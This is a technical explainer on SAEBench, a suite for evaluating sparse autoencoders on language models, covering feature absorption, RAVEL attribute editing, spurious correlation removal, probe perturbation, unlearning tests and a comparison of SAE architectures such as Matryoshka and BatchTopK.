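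*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports such a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", has absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

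The sparsity penalty favors feature absorption whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S" and "pig" implies "mammal". For example, in a model with two neurons, "starts with S" could be the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" could be (0, 1). The token "short" would then have activation (1, 1), and other words that start with S would have (1, 0) plus directions of their own.

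An SAE with one latent per direction activates both on "short", each at 1, so the L1 norm is 2. Another SAE can give the specific latent the direction (0.71, 0.71), which reconstructs "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41. The general latent must then be zero on "short", which an encoder row of (1, −1) achieves because 1 − 1 = 0. It still activates as before on other S words. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty. Its general latent looks like "starts with S" but misses "short". In the earlier "red triangle" case, by contrast, the separate concepts had no latents left.

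Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with a small SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. When they made one feature occur only alongside a more common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature, and the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present. The other two latents were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this set-up, and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

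### Why SAEBench detects absorption without ablation

First letters make a convenient test because the correct label is certain for every word in the model's vocabulary. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts containing a few solved examples and ending with a line such as "dog has the first letter:", and examined the activation on "dog". They looked for words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They then estimated how ablating each active latent would change the model's preference for the correct letter over the other 25. A word counted as absorbed only if one latent had a far larger estimated effect than the rest and overlapped with the probe's direction.

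This criterion has the advantage of showing that the model uses what the absorbing latent contains. For "short", ablating latent 1085 had a large effect, which disappeared when Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent. So the model was using the latent's small "starts with S" component to spell the word.

The criterion fails, however, in the later layers. The model predicts the letter from the last position in the prompt, so it must first copy the information there from "dog". Gemma-2-2B has done this by about layer 17 of 26, and after that, changing the activation on "dog" hardly affects the answer. The criterion also undercounts absorption in the earlier layers, because it misses words on which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires, but too weakly. Karvonen and colleagues found that in some SAEs most cases were of one or both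 of these kinds.

SAEBench therefore measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. This needs no ablation, works at any layer and accounts for partial absorption. Unlike ablation, however, it doesn't show whether the model uses that contribution. The experiment on latent 1085 suggests that the two methods agree where both apply, but it is a single case from an early layer.

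### The absorption score

SAEBench trains a probe for each letter on 80 percent of the vocabulary's alphabetic tokens and keeps the rest for testing. It then uses sparse probing to find the main latents for the letter, starting with the best single latent and adding another only if this raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected tokens that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tokens that are selected). Adding latents allows for cases where an SAE harmlessly splits a letter across several latents. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for lowercase l and capital L, and neither alone should count as the whole letter.

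A latent's contribution is its value multiplied by the overlap between its decoder direction and the probe's direction, with both directions scaled to length 1. A test token counts as a case of absorption under three conditions:

- The probe classifies its first letter correctly, which shows that the information is present in the activation.
- The main latents together contribute less along the probe's direction than the activation itself contains.
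- Other latents with positive contributions make up at least a set share of what the activation contains.

For such a token the score is:

```
absorption = absorbing contribution
             / (absorbing contribution + main contribution)
```

Suppose the activation for "short" measures 10 along the "starts with S" direction. The main latent has a value of 2.5 and an overlap of 0.8, so it contributes 2. A latent for the word itself has a value of 20 and an overlap of 0.3, so it contributes 6. The main latent contributes less than the full 10, and the word's latent contributes 60 percent of it. The absorption score is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. SAEBench subtracts this score from 1 so that higher is better, and reports 0.25.

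Tokens that fail the second or third condition score zero. The SAE's result is the average score over all test tokens that the probe classified correctly. If 4 in 100 of these tokens had an absorption of 0.75 and the others had none, the average would be 0.03 and the reported value would be 1 − 0.03 = 0.97.

The score leaves out information that the SAE has lost. In the example, the two latents account for 8 of the 10 units, so 2 are lost. If the word latent contributed nothing, 8 would be lost, but absorption would be 0/(0 + 2) = 0 and the token would get a perfect reported value of 1. An SAE can therefore look free of absorption because it represents first letters badly, so the result should be read alongside a measure of how well the SAE's latents detect the letters.

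The score can also overstate absorption. The published version sets the minimum share in the third condition to zero and has no minimum overlap for individual latents (the beta was stricter), so any active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have an overlap of about 0.02, positive or negative. If 50 unrelated latents were active at a value of 10, half with an overlap of 0.02 and half with −0.02, their contributions of 5 and −5 would cancel in the reconstruction, but the score would count only the 5. If the main latents contributed 9.5 out of 10, the token would get an absorption score of 5/14.5, or 0.34, although no latent had absorbed the letter.

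This effect should grow with the number of active latents (L0), but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption at higher L0, so it cannot be the main cause of their results. It could still obscure differences between SAEs. Chanin's audit can't show whether it does, because he excluded absorption on the grounds that it tests for one specific failure rather than general quality.

### The limits of labelled concepts

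At k = 1, the 35 original tasks involve at most 35 latents, or about one in 1,900 in an SAE with 65,536 latents. The 113 tasks in sae-probes raise this to about one in 580. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. That fraction is not a random sample, because people label concepts they already find interesting or easy to label. An SAE could be excellent at finding concepts outside the tests without scoring higher on either one.

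The language model may also lack a labelled concept or divide it differently. An SAE shouldn't be expected to have a single latent for "accountant" if the language model has no single feature for it. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B, and attribute this to its weaker grasp of spelling, professions and demographic groups. The absorption test partly controls for this by dropping tokens that the probe misclassifies. Sparse probing has no such filter, so a low score can be due to the language model, the labels or the SAE.

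First letters are also an unusual choice of concept. The word "short" always starts with S, and each letter covers many words that could have latents of their own. Together, these conditions favour absorption. Concepts such as "mammal" or "Asia" also include more specific ones, but a model processing text about a pig on a farm may not represent "mammal" at all, and then there is nothing to absorb. An SAE whose letter latents fail to fire on some words with that letter might still track such concepts well. The sparsity argument gives good reason to expect absorption wherever one feature always accompanies another, but a score based on 26 letters cannot show how common it is in the rest of the dictionary.

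## Tests by intervention: RAVEL, correlation removal, probe perturbation and unlearning

Sparse probing and the absorption score only involve reading latents. In four other SAEBench tests, researchers change latents and measure the effect. RAVEL and the unlearning test measure the effect on the language model's answers, while spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measure the effect on the accuracy of probes applied to the edited activation.

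### Reading, steering and removing

A latent can fire reliably on a concept without representing all of it. For example, a latent might fire on biographies of nurses because they mention hospitals. A probe on that latent could identify nurses with high accuracy. But if the latent's decoder direction represents only hospitals, setting the latent to zero removes the information about hospitals and leaves everything else the model represents about nursing. The latent's activations alone can't distinguish this case from one in which it represents the whole concept, but editing the latent can, because the edit acts through the decoder.

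The test result also depends on how the latents are edited. Suppose three latents represent "female" in an activation and contribute 5, 3 and 2 along the direction of a gender probe, which classifies the activation as female when the total is above zero. Pushing the first latent down until it contributes −10 lowers the total to −5 and flips the classification, although the other two latents still carry half of the concept. Setting the first latent to zero leaves a total of 5, so the classification stays the same, and the concept is removed only when all three latents are set to zero.

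Karvonen and colleagues say they use zero-ablation in SCR and TPP because edits that set latents to new values, as in RAVEL and the unlearning test, can succeed by moving a few influential latents even when many others share the concept. Zeroing removes a concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found all of its latents. SCR and TPP are meant to test both for this completeness and for isolation, which means that different concepts have different latents.

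In SCR and TPP, SAEBench also adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back after the edit. The edit then changes the activation by exactly the latent's contribution, and a poor reconstruction does not by itself disturb the probe. In the earlier toy case, the reconstruction fell short of the activation by (0.03, 0.04), so setting the recipe latent to zero leaves (0.03, 0.04).

### RAVEL: moving Paris to Japan

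Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a dataset of things that each have several attributes, such as cities with a country, a continent and a language. If an SAE represents these attributes separately, a researcher should be able to make the model place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

The edit copies latent values from one city to the other. The researcher runs the model on a sentence about Paris and another about Tokyo, and encodes the activation on each city's name, using the last token if the name has several. A learned mask then decides which latents to copy. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, each latent has a trainable number m, and its new value is a mixture:

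```
w = σ(m / T)
new value = (1 − w) × value on Paris + w × value on Tokyo
```

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature that falls during training. With m = 2 and T = 1, w is 0.88, so the new value is mostly Tokyo's. By T = 0.1, w is almost 1. For a latent with m = −2, w falls from 0.12 to almost 0 over the same range. Early in training, each latent is therefore a mixture of the two values, which lets gradients adjust m. By the end, each latent is either copied or left unchanged.

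Suppose a "France" latent has the value 6 on Paris and 0 on Tokyo, a "Japan" latent has 0 and 7, and a "French language" latent has 5 and 0. A good mask for the country attribute copies the first two values from Tokyo and keeps the third from Paris, giving 0, 7 and 5. The decoder turns these values into an activation that replaces the original one on "Paris", and the model completes the sentence.

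SAEBench trains the mask on 7,000 examples and tests it on another 3,000. Half of the training examples reward changing the target attribute, and half reward leaving the others alone. The test gives three scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives Tokyo's value.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the model still gives Paris's value.
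- Disentanglement is the average of the two.

Chanin ran the test five times on two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE with 65,000 latents averaged 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation, which gives 0.706 for disentanglement. Edits with this SAE therefore gave the target attribute its new value about two times in three, and changed or spoiled an attribute they should have left alone about one time in four. The SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.696 for disentanglement.

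Like the automated interpretability score, this score has a floor well above zero. An edit that never affected the model's answers would score 0 for cause and close to 1 for isolation, averaging about 0.5, because SAEBench selects entities and prompts that the model already handles well. Copying the whole activation fails on isolation instead, because it changes every attribute at once. Huang and colleagues found that this scored about 0.40 on Llama2-7B, a larger model from Meta.

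As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised "skyline" that chooses its own directions in the activation instead of using an SAE's latents. It combines a learned mask with distributed alignment search, which uses the results of interventions to find directions that control an attribute. The skyline scored 0.87. If 0.5 is the floor, the Gemma Scope SAEs cover a little over half the distance from the floor to the skyline. The skyline had more parameters and ten passes through the training data instead of two, so some of the remaining gap may come from training rather than flaws in the SAEs.

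A perfect score may be impossible because the language model itself may not represent two attributes separately. On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that five supervised methods all had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. SAEBench tests cities on country, continent and language, so it includes the difficult pair of country and language. It also tests Nobel laureates on country of birth, field and gender.

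The layer also affects the score. With the best supervised method, isolation for the country attribute rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 of Llama2-7B to 0.8 at layer 16. Two SAEs of equal quality could therefore get different scores because they are at different layers.

SAEBench's results are also not comparable with those in the original RAVEL paper, where an SAE scored 0.47 to 0.49 and the best supervised method scored 0.60 to 0.66. The two evaluations used different language models and attributes. Huang and colleagues also chose the SAE's latents with a linear classifier, while SAEBench trains a mask directly on whether the edits work, which should find a better set of latents if one exists.

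This supervision limits what a high score means. A high score shows that some set of latents can change one attribute in the model's output while mostly preserving the others, which is stronger evidence of control than probing can give. It does not show that the set is small, that a person could describe the latents in it, or that anyone could find it without thousands of labelled examples.

RAVEL scores also depend partly on reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues leave the error term out of this test because adding it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. The edited activation therefore lacks whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the model may give a wrong answer even if the mask selects the right latents.

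### Spurious correlation removal: professors and nurses

SCR automates SHIFT, a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by Marks, Rager and colleagues. In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and ablates those that seem irrelevant to its task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024).

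The standard example uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. The researcher trains a linear probe on a biased selection of only male professors and female nurses, so the probe can separate the two groups by profession, gender or both. The researcher then tests it on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

On the balanced set, a probe that relies on both profession and gender cues must make mistakes. In half of the biographies the cues agree, and the probe's prediction can match both labels. In the other half they disagree, as with a female professor, so any prediction matches one label and not the other. The probe's accuracies on profession and gender therefore sum to at most 1.5, an average of 0.75.

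Suppose gender is the unwanted cue. The researcher trains a second probe to predict gender and ranks the latents by their attribution to it:

```
attribution = (decoder direction · probe weights)
              × (mean value on female texts − mean value on male texts)
```

A latent whose decoder direction has a product of 0.5 with the probe weights, and which averages 4 on female texts and 1 on male texts, gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A latent that averages 10 on both gets zero, however strongly it fires. So does the hospital latent from the earlier example if its direction has no overlap with the probe's. SCR takes the latents with the largest attributions, whether positive or negative, sets them to zero and measures the biased probe's accuracy on profession again:

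```
SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before)
      / (oracle accuracy − accuracy before)
```

The oracle is a probe trained directly on the wanted label. If accuracy is 0.60 before ablation, 0.75 after it and 0.95 for the oracle, the score is 0.15/0.35 = 0.43, meaning the ablation closed 43 percent of the gap to the oracle. If accuracy instead fell to 0.55 after ablation, the score would be −0.14.

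Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable across pairs of labels, but it also magnifies small changes when the gap is narrow. If the biased probe started at an accuracy of 0.85, each percentage point of accuracy would change the score by 0.10.

In practice the roles of the two cues can be reversed. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, Karvonen and colleagues found that the biased probe relied mostly on gender, so ablating gender latents improved its accuracy on profession. On Gemma-2-2B the probe relied mostly on profession, so to get a measurable improvement they had to ablate profession latents and score the probe on gender. With the most successful SAE, accuracy on gender for the professor and nurse pair rose from 0.64 to 0.83, while accuracy on profession fell from 0.86 to 0.65. The sum of the two accuracies barely changed, from 1.50 to 1.48, so the probe mainly switched from one cue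 to the other. This is a fair test of whether an SAE separates the concepts, but it doesn't show gender bias being removed from a classifier.

The balance between the cues depends on the batch size used to train the probe. With large batches on Gemma-2-2B, the biased probe's accuracy on gender was below 0.55, so it had almost no gender signal to use if the other cue was removed. Smaller batches produced a more even mixture. SAEBench uses batches of 16 and averages over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the Amazon pairs, the second cue is whether the review is positive.

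Karvonen and colleagues first replaced the human inspection in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, to judge which latents were related to each concept. Its ratings agreed only moderately with their manual labels, and it tended to miss related latents. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench omits the judge. This makes the tests much cheaper, but an SAE can now score highly without any person or model having identified what the ablated latents mean.

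A high SCR score does show that a limited number of latents carries much of the information a biased probe uses for one cue, and that removing them leaves the other cue usable. In the 2024 paper's test on Pythia-70M, ablating latents in a single TopK SAE raised a biased probe's accuracy on profession from 59 to 90 percent. This was slightly more than the 88 percent that Marks and colleagues' approach achieved with 16 older SAEs spread across the model.

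A high SCR score is weaker evidence that the unwanted concept was completely removed than the argument for zero-ablation suggests. Suppose that for a female professor, gender pushes the probe towards "nurse" with a strength of 3 and profession pushes it towards "professor" with a strength of 2, so the probe answers "nurse". Removing half of the gender signal reduces its strength to 1.5, and the probe then correctly answers "professor". If all the biographies were like this one, the SCR score would be perfect even though half of the gender signal remained.

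### Targeted probe perturbation: one class at a time

SCR needs texts that each have two labels, so that a researcher can select texts in which the labels coincide, and few datasets have them. TPP works with any dataset whose texts are divided into several classes. For TPP, SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

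The researcher trains a separate probe for each class, for example to distinguish dentists from a random mixture of the other professions. For each class, TPP then selects the latents with the highest attribution to its probe. Unlike SCR, it ignores latents with negative attributions, because it is looking for those that contribute to the class. It sets the selected latents to zero and measures how much accuracy every probe loses:

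```
TPP = average drop for the probe of the target class
      − average drop for the probes of the other classes
```

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 0.20 and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 0.03, the score for that class is 0.17. SAEBench averages this score over the target classes.

The SAEBench paper and the release post by Karvonen and colleagues both give a formula for this score with the opposite sign. It subtracts accuracy before ablation from accuracy after it, so the two drops appear as −0.20 and −0.03, and the result is −0.20 − (−0.03) = −0.17. A good SAE would get a negative score. This must be a slip, since higher scores are meant to be better in both texts and the published results for good SAEs are positive. Chanin defines the score in words, as the drop for the target class minus the drop for the others.

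The maximum TPP score is also well below 1. If half of the test texts belong to the target class, a probe with no information about the class still gets about half of them right. A probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can then lose only about 0.45, so a TPP score of 0.40 is close to the maximum.

SAEs with different faults can get the same score. An SAE with drops of 0.20 for the target class and 0.03 for the other classes scores 0.17, and so does one with drops of 0.40 and 0.23. The first removes less of the target class but hardly affects the others, while the second removes most of the target class but also does considerable damage to the others, perhaps because some of its latents represent office work common to accountants and attorneys. Anyone choosing an SAE for editing would want to see the two drops separately.

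A high TPP score therefore shows that the selected latents matter more to their own class's probe than to the probes of similar classes. Without the judge, a high score does not require sparse latents. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained ReLU SAE with about 9,000 active latents did relatively well.

Neither TPP nor SCR measures any change in what the language model does. The probes read the edited activation directly, so an SAE could do well on both even if later layers made no use of the information that the probes read. Because the rest of the model does not have to run, Karvonen and colleagues could compute both scores in seconds from stored activations, whereas RAVEL, in which the model has to complete each prompt, takes 45 minutes per SAE according to SAEBench's timings. Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP because, he argues, they do not reliably track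 an SAE's quality.

### The number of latents to ablate

SCR and TPP both require choosing how many latents to set to zero, and published accounts differ on the standard number. The SAEBench paper tests 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and presents its main results for 20 because a person could still inspect that many by hand. Chanin calls 10 the canonical setting. The table gives his averages over five runs for each of the two Gemma Scope SAEs.

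| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents | TPP, 16,000 latents | TPP, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

Going from 10 to 20 latents raises the wider SAE's SCR score by half and nearly doubles both TPP scores, so a score is hard to interpret without its setting. At both settings, TPP is far below its ceiling of roughly 0.45. The target probes lose almost no accuracy, presumably because dozens or hundreds of other latents still carry information about the class.

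SCR, by contrast, peaks at 50 ablated latents on the narrower SAE and is lower at 500, probably because ablating that many also removes some of the wanted cue. The narrower SAE scores clearly higher at 10, while the wider one scores slightly higher at 500, though that difference is within the noise of single runs. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that the differences between architectures were consistent from 5 to 50 ablated latents but not at 500. They consider 500 too many for anyone to reasonably inspect, which is a good reason to prefer a small number but does not settle the choice between 10 and 20.

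### Unlearning: removing a subject

The unlearning test comes closest to a practical use. The aim is to remove a language model's knowledge of one subject without harming the rest of its knowledge, using a method from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024). The subject is hazardous biology, as covered by the multiple-choice questions in WMDP-bio, a public test set.

SAEBench compares how often each latent fires on a forget set of biology texts and a retain set from Wikipedia. It discards latents that fire too often on the retain set and, of the rest, selects those that fire most often on the forget set. Whenever a selected latent is active, SAEBench replaces its value with a negative one. This pushes the activation away from the latent's direction, a stronger edit than setting the latent's value to zero.

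The model then answers the WMDP-bio questions and general knowledge questions from MMLU on American history, geography, computer science and human ageing. SAEBench uses only questions that the unedited model answers correctly however the options are ordered, so accuracy starts at 1 on both sets. It tries 16 combinations of the limit on retain-set firing, the number of latents and the strength of the negative value. Among the combinations that keep accuracy on the MMLU subjects above 0.99, it takes the lowest accuracy on WMDP-bio.

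Suppose one combination leaves accuracy at 0.998 on the retained subjects and 0.80 on biology, a second leaves 0.993 and 0.65, and a third leaves 0.97 and 0.30. The third removes the most biology but fails the 0.99 rule, so the result is the second combination's 0.65. The model can no longer answer about a third of the biology questions it could answer before. Without the rule, an SAE could score very well by making the model unable to answer anything.

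An unlearning test works only if the model has the relevant knowledge to begin with. Gemma-2-2B did poorly on most existing unlearning test sets even before any edit, and Karvonen and colleagues found only one on which it did well enough for a meaningful measurement. The unlearning score therefore depends on a single subject, while SCR averages over eight pairs of classes.

The layer matters here too. On the deepest layers that Karvonen and colleagues tested, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, the Gemma Scope SAEs scored near zero at every width. The model may have already retrieved the relevant facts by then, making it too late to edit the biology latents. If so, a score near zero reflects the SAE's location in the model rather than the quality of its latents.

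A high score shows that at least one of the 16 edits makes the model fail many of these biology questions while barely reducing its accuracy on four other subjects. It does not show that the edit was precise within biology, because none of those four subjects covers harmless biology such as botany, so a model that had lost the whole field could also score well. It also does not show that the knowledge is gone. Setting latents that respond to biological terms to strongly negative values might disrupt the model whenever those terms appear, and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions cannot distinguish that disruption from lost knowledge.

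## A controlled comparison: SAEBench's 200 autoencoders

Running all eight tests on two public SAEs doesn't show which design is better if the SAEs also differ in training data, length of training or sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained more than 200 SAEs under shared settings and released them with the software.

### Five requirements and their cost

Karvonen and colleagues set five requirements for the suite:

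- Diversity: the metrics should cover everything from reconstruction to practical tasks, because a single metric can hide trade-offs.
- Extensibility: a standard structure should make it easy to add new tests.
- Speed: testing one SAE should take no more than one to two hours.
- Automation: a single script should run every test.
- Reproducibility: every metric should be deterministic, so that comparisons between designs are fair.

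SAEBench largely meets the first two. Its tests cover four abilities, it accepts any SAE that can encode and decode activations, and its developers added sae-probes after publication. It is almost fully automated, though users must first get an OpenAI key for the interpretability judge and request access to the biology data for unlearning.

Reproducibility is the weakest of the five. The developers maintain a version of the software that fixes the version of every dependency, and they say it reproduces the paper's results. But according to the documentation of *SAE Bench*, some scores can change slightly with the batch size. Interpretability scores also depend on a commercial language model that its owner can alter or withdraw.

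The table gives the running times Karvonen and colleagues measured for SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup covers work such as training probes, which can be reused for later SAEs.

| Test | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of setup |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 45 | 45 |
| Feature absorption | 26 | 33 |
| Unlearning | 10 | 33 |
| Reconstruction and sparsity | 9 | 0 |
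| Automated interpretability | 9 | 0 |
| SCR | 6 | 22 |
| Sparse probing | 3 | 15 |
| TPP | 2 | 5 |
| Total, as published | 110 | 152 |

The paper's text gives lower totals, 65 minutes per SAE and 107 for setup, because it leaves out RAVEL. Even with RAVEL, evaluating one SAE takes less than two hours after setup. But a new design needs testing at several levels of sparsity, and six SAEs would take about 13.5 hours including setup. The addition of sae-probes has since raised the totals to 115 minutes per SAE and 177 for setup.

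Training is cheap too. In the comments on his team's release announcement, Karvonen estimated that about $1 of computing would train six SAEs with 16,000 latents on 200 million tokens.

### What the common settings make it possible to infer

The experiment combines seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents), six target values of L0 (20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640) and two language models, for a full grid of 252 SAEs. Half are trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and half on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size.

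If two of these SAEs have the same width and L0 but different absorption scores, the cause can't be the language model, the layer or the training data. The comparison between Matryoshka and BatchTopK is especially well controlled because SAEBench's Matryoshka SAEs also use the BatchTopK rule to choose active latents. The main difference is that the Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct the activation from several nested parts of the dictionary.

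The common settings still leave some differences uncontrolled. Designs outside the TopK family can miss their target L0, and the actual values run from about 20 to 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare curves over a range of L0. A shared learning rate may also suit some designs better than others.

The autoencoders were trained on equal amounts of data but with unequal compute. Training compute grows in proportion to width, and Bussmann and colleagues report that using five nested levels made Matryoshka training take about 50 percent longer. The experiment compares the designs when they are trained on the same tokens, and the results might differ if each had the same training budget.

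Finally, because there is one SAE for each combination, a single difference could be due to chance in training. A lead that persists over several neighbouring L0 values is more convincing. This is one reason Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new design to train SAEs across L0 values from 20 to 200, alongside matched baselines.

Short training is unlikely to explain the large differences. When Karvonen and colleagues tested TopK and ReLU SAEs at intervals during training, many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the total, and continued to improve slowly after that. The researchers caution that wide dictionaries may benefit from more training.

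### Matryoshka SAEs lead on five of eight metrics

On Gemma-2-2B with 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values of about 40 to 200. Above 200, they often lost their advantage. At L0 values below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, and ahead of P-anneal and ReLU.

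Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's SAEs as baselines and found that, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for BatchTopK. Its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, it used one latent for each first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK.

The earlier toy example, in which the word "short" has activation (1, 1), shows how nesting reduces absorption. The general "starts with S" latent has direction (1, 0), and an ordinary SAE lowered its loss by leaving that latent at zero.

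Suppose the smaller part of a Matryoshka dictionary contains only the general latent. If that latent stays at zero on "short", the smaller part reconstructs (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it fires at 1, the reconstruction is (1, 0), with an error of 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly in both cases, so the total loss is lower when the general latent fires. But this adds an active latent on "short", leaving fewer for everything else at a given L0, which is probably why Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly less well.

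The evidence is narrower than the count of five makes it look. In the March 2025 update to their release post, Karvonen and colleagues describe Matryoshka as only "near best" on sparse probing. SCR, TPP and sparse probing all use the same collections of biographies and Amazon reviews. Chanin also advises against using SCR and TPP at all.

That leaves absorption and RAVEL. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also lists these two as still favouring Matryoshka after Chanin's audit. The absorption result confirms that the design does what its inventors intended. RAVEL is better evidence of general quality because it measures changes in the language model's answers, which the design was not meant to improve. Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, so confirmation from an independent group would be useful.

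Among the other designs, ReLU was the worst on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. But ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 had the highest scores of any design on sparse probing with one latent. Karvonen and colleagues often found the remaining five designs difficult to tell apart on SAEBench's metrics, although their inventors had mostly presented them as improvements in reconstruction.

The differences that did appear did not always match the ranking on reconstruction. P-anneal did better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. Gulko and colleagues tested 36 of the same SAEs with CE-Bench, leaving out Matryoshka. They found TopK and P-anneal the most interpretable, although P-anneal had been second to last on reconstruction at low L0.

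### Width and sparsity

Changing the width or the sparsity of an SAE improves some scores and worsens others. The table shows four metrics on Gemma-2-2B.

| Metric | L0 that tends to score best | Effect of going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | High | Better for every design |
| Automated interpretability | Low | Better for every design |
| Absorption | High | Worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
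| SCR | Moderate | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka |

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes the declines in performance at greater width. As a dictionary grows, several specific latents may replace one general latent, as in the earlier punctuation example. Interpretability scores can then rise, but ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of the general concept. A Matryoshka SAE has to keep general latents in the small parts of its dictionary, however large the whole dictionary becomes.

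SAEBench also considers a simpler explanation for the SCR result. Ablating 20 latents affects 0.12 percent of a dictionary with 16,384 latents but only 0.03 percent of one with 65,536. To check this, it compares the two widths with 5 to 500 latents ablated and reports that designs other than Matryoshka still did worse at the larger width. According to the figure caption, ReLU was an exception, improving with width from very low scores.

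This check doesn't fully separate the two explanations. At any given budget, the wider SAE still has a smaller share of its latents ablated, but this matters only if concepts occupy more latents in the wider SAE. If "female" had a single latent in each SAE, ablating that latent would remove the concept regardless of the SAE's width. The simpler explanation therefore also depends on something like feature splitting.

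The larger budgets can show whether ablating more latents makes up for the splitting. If "female" had 20 latents in the narrow SAE and 60 in the wide one, a budget of 100 could cover both. A gap at that budget would suggest a different problem, such as absorption, in which latents for other things encode part of the concept. In Chanin's runs on two Gemma Scope SAEs, the narrower SAE's lead on SCR shrank as the budget grew and was gone by 500. For that pair, at least, much of the apparent harm from width came from the small budget.

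Sparsity involves a similar compromise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance across metrics, but a different range could be better for a single purpose. Scores on RAVEL and TPP, for example, were higher at values above 400, which surprised them because researchers usually work between 20 and 200. They suggest that a very sparse SAE has to pack several concepts into each latent, as in the "red triangle" example. That is plausible for RAVEL, but an untrained SAE with about 9,000 active latents scored high on TPP, so that test may simply reward dense SAEs.

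### What carried over to other models

On Pythia-160M, reconstruction trends were the same as on Gemma-2-2B, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. This may be because the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well, but the experiment can't confirm that, because the two language models differ in more than size. Karvonen and colleagues base their main conclusions on Gemma. According to the release post, Matryoshka's advantage is clearest at 65,000 latents and may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries, so an experiment that saves compute by using 16,000 latents could miss it.

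Karvonen and colleagues found the same effects of width in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 to 1 million latents, which they tested on three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Loss recovered and automated interpretability improved with width, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse. Google DeepMind trained these SAEs for longer and on different data, so the pattern does not depend on SAEBench's training recipe. But all of these SAEs use JumpReLU, so the results don't show whether Matryoshka's lead also holds on a larger model or at other layers.

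### The case against a single score

SAEBench has no overall ranking. Karvonen and colleagues argue that users have different needs, that the metrics differ in scale and noise, and that any weighting of the metrics would be arbitrary.

The scores at an L0 of 40 show the problem with scales. If absorption is scored so that higher is better, Matryoshka has 0.70 for explained variance and 0.95 for absorption, while BatchTopK has 0.72 and 0.51. With equal weights, Matryoshka wins by 0.825 to 0.615, and BatchTopK would win only if explained variance had more than about 96 percent of the weight. This is little evidence of which property matters more, because a difference of 0.02 in explained variance may be large among good SAEs. Dividing each metric by its spread would not solve the problem, since adding one very bad SAE to the comparison would change the spread and therefore the effective weights.

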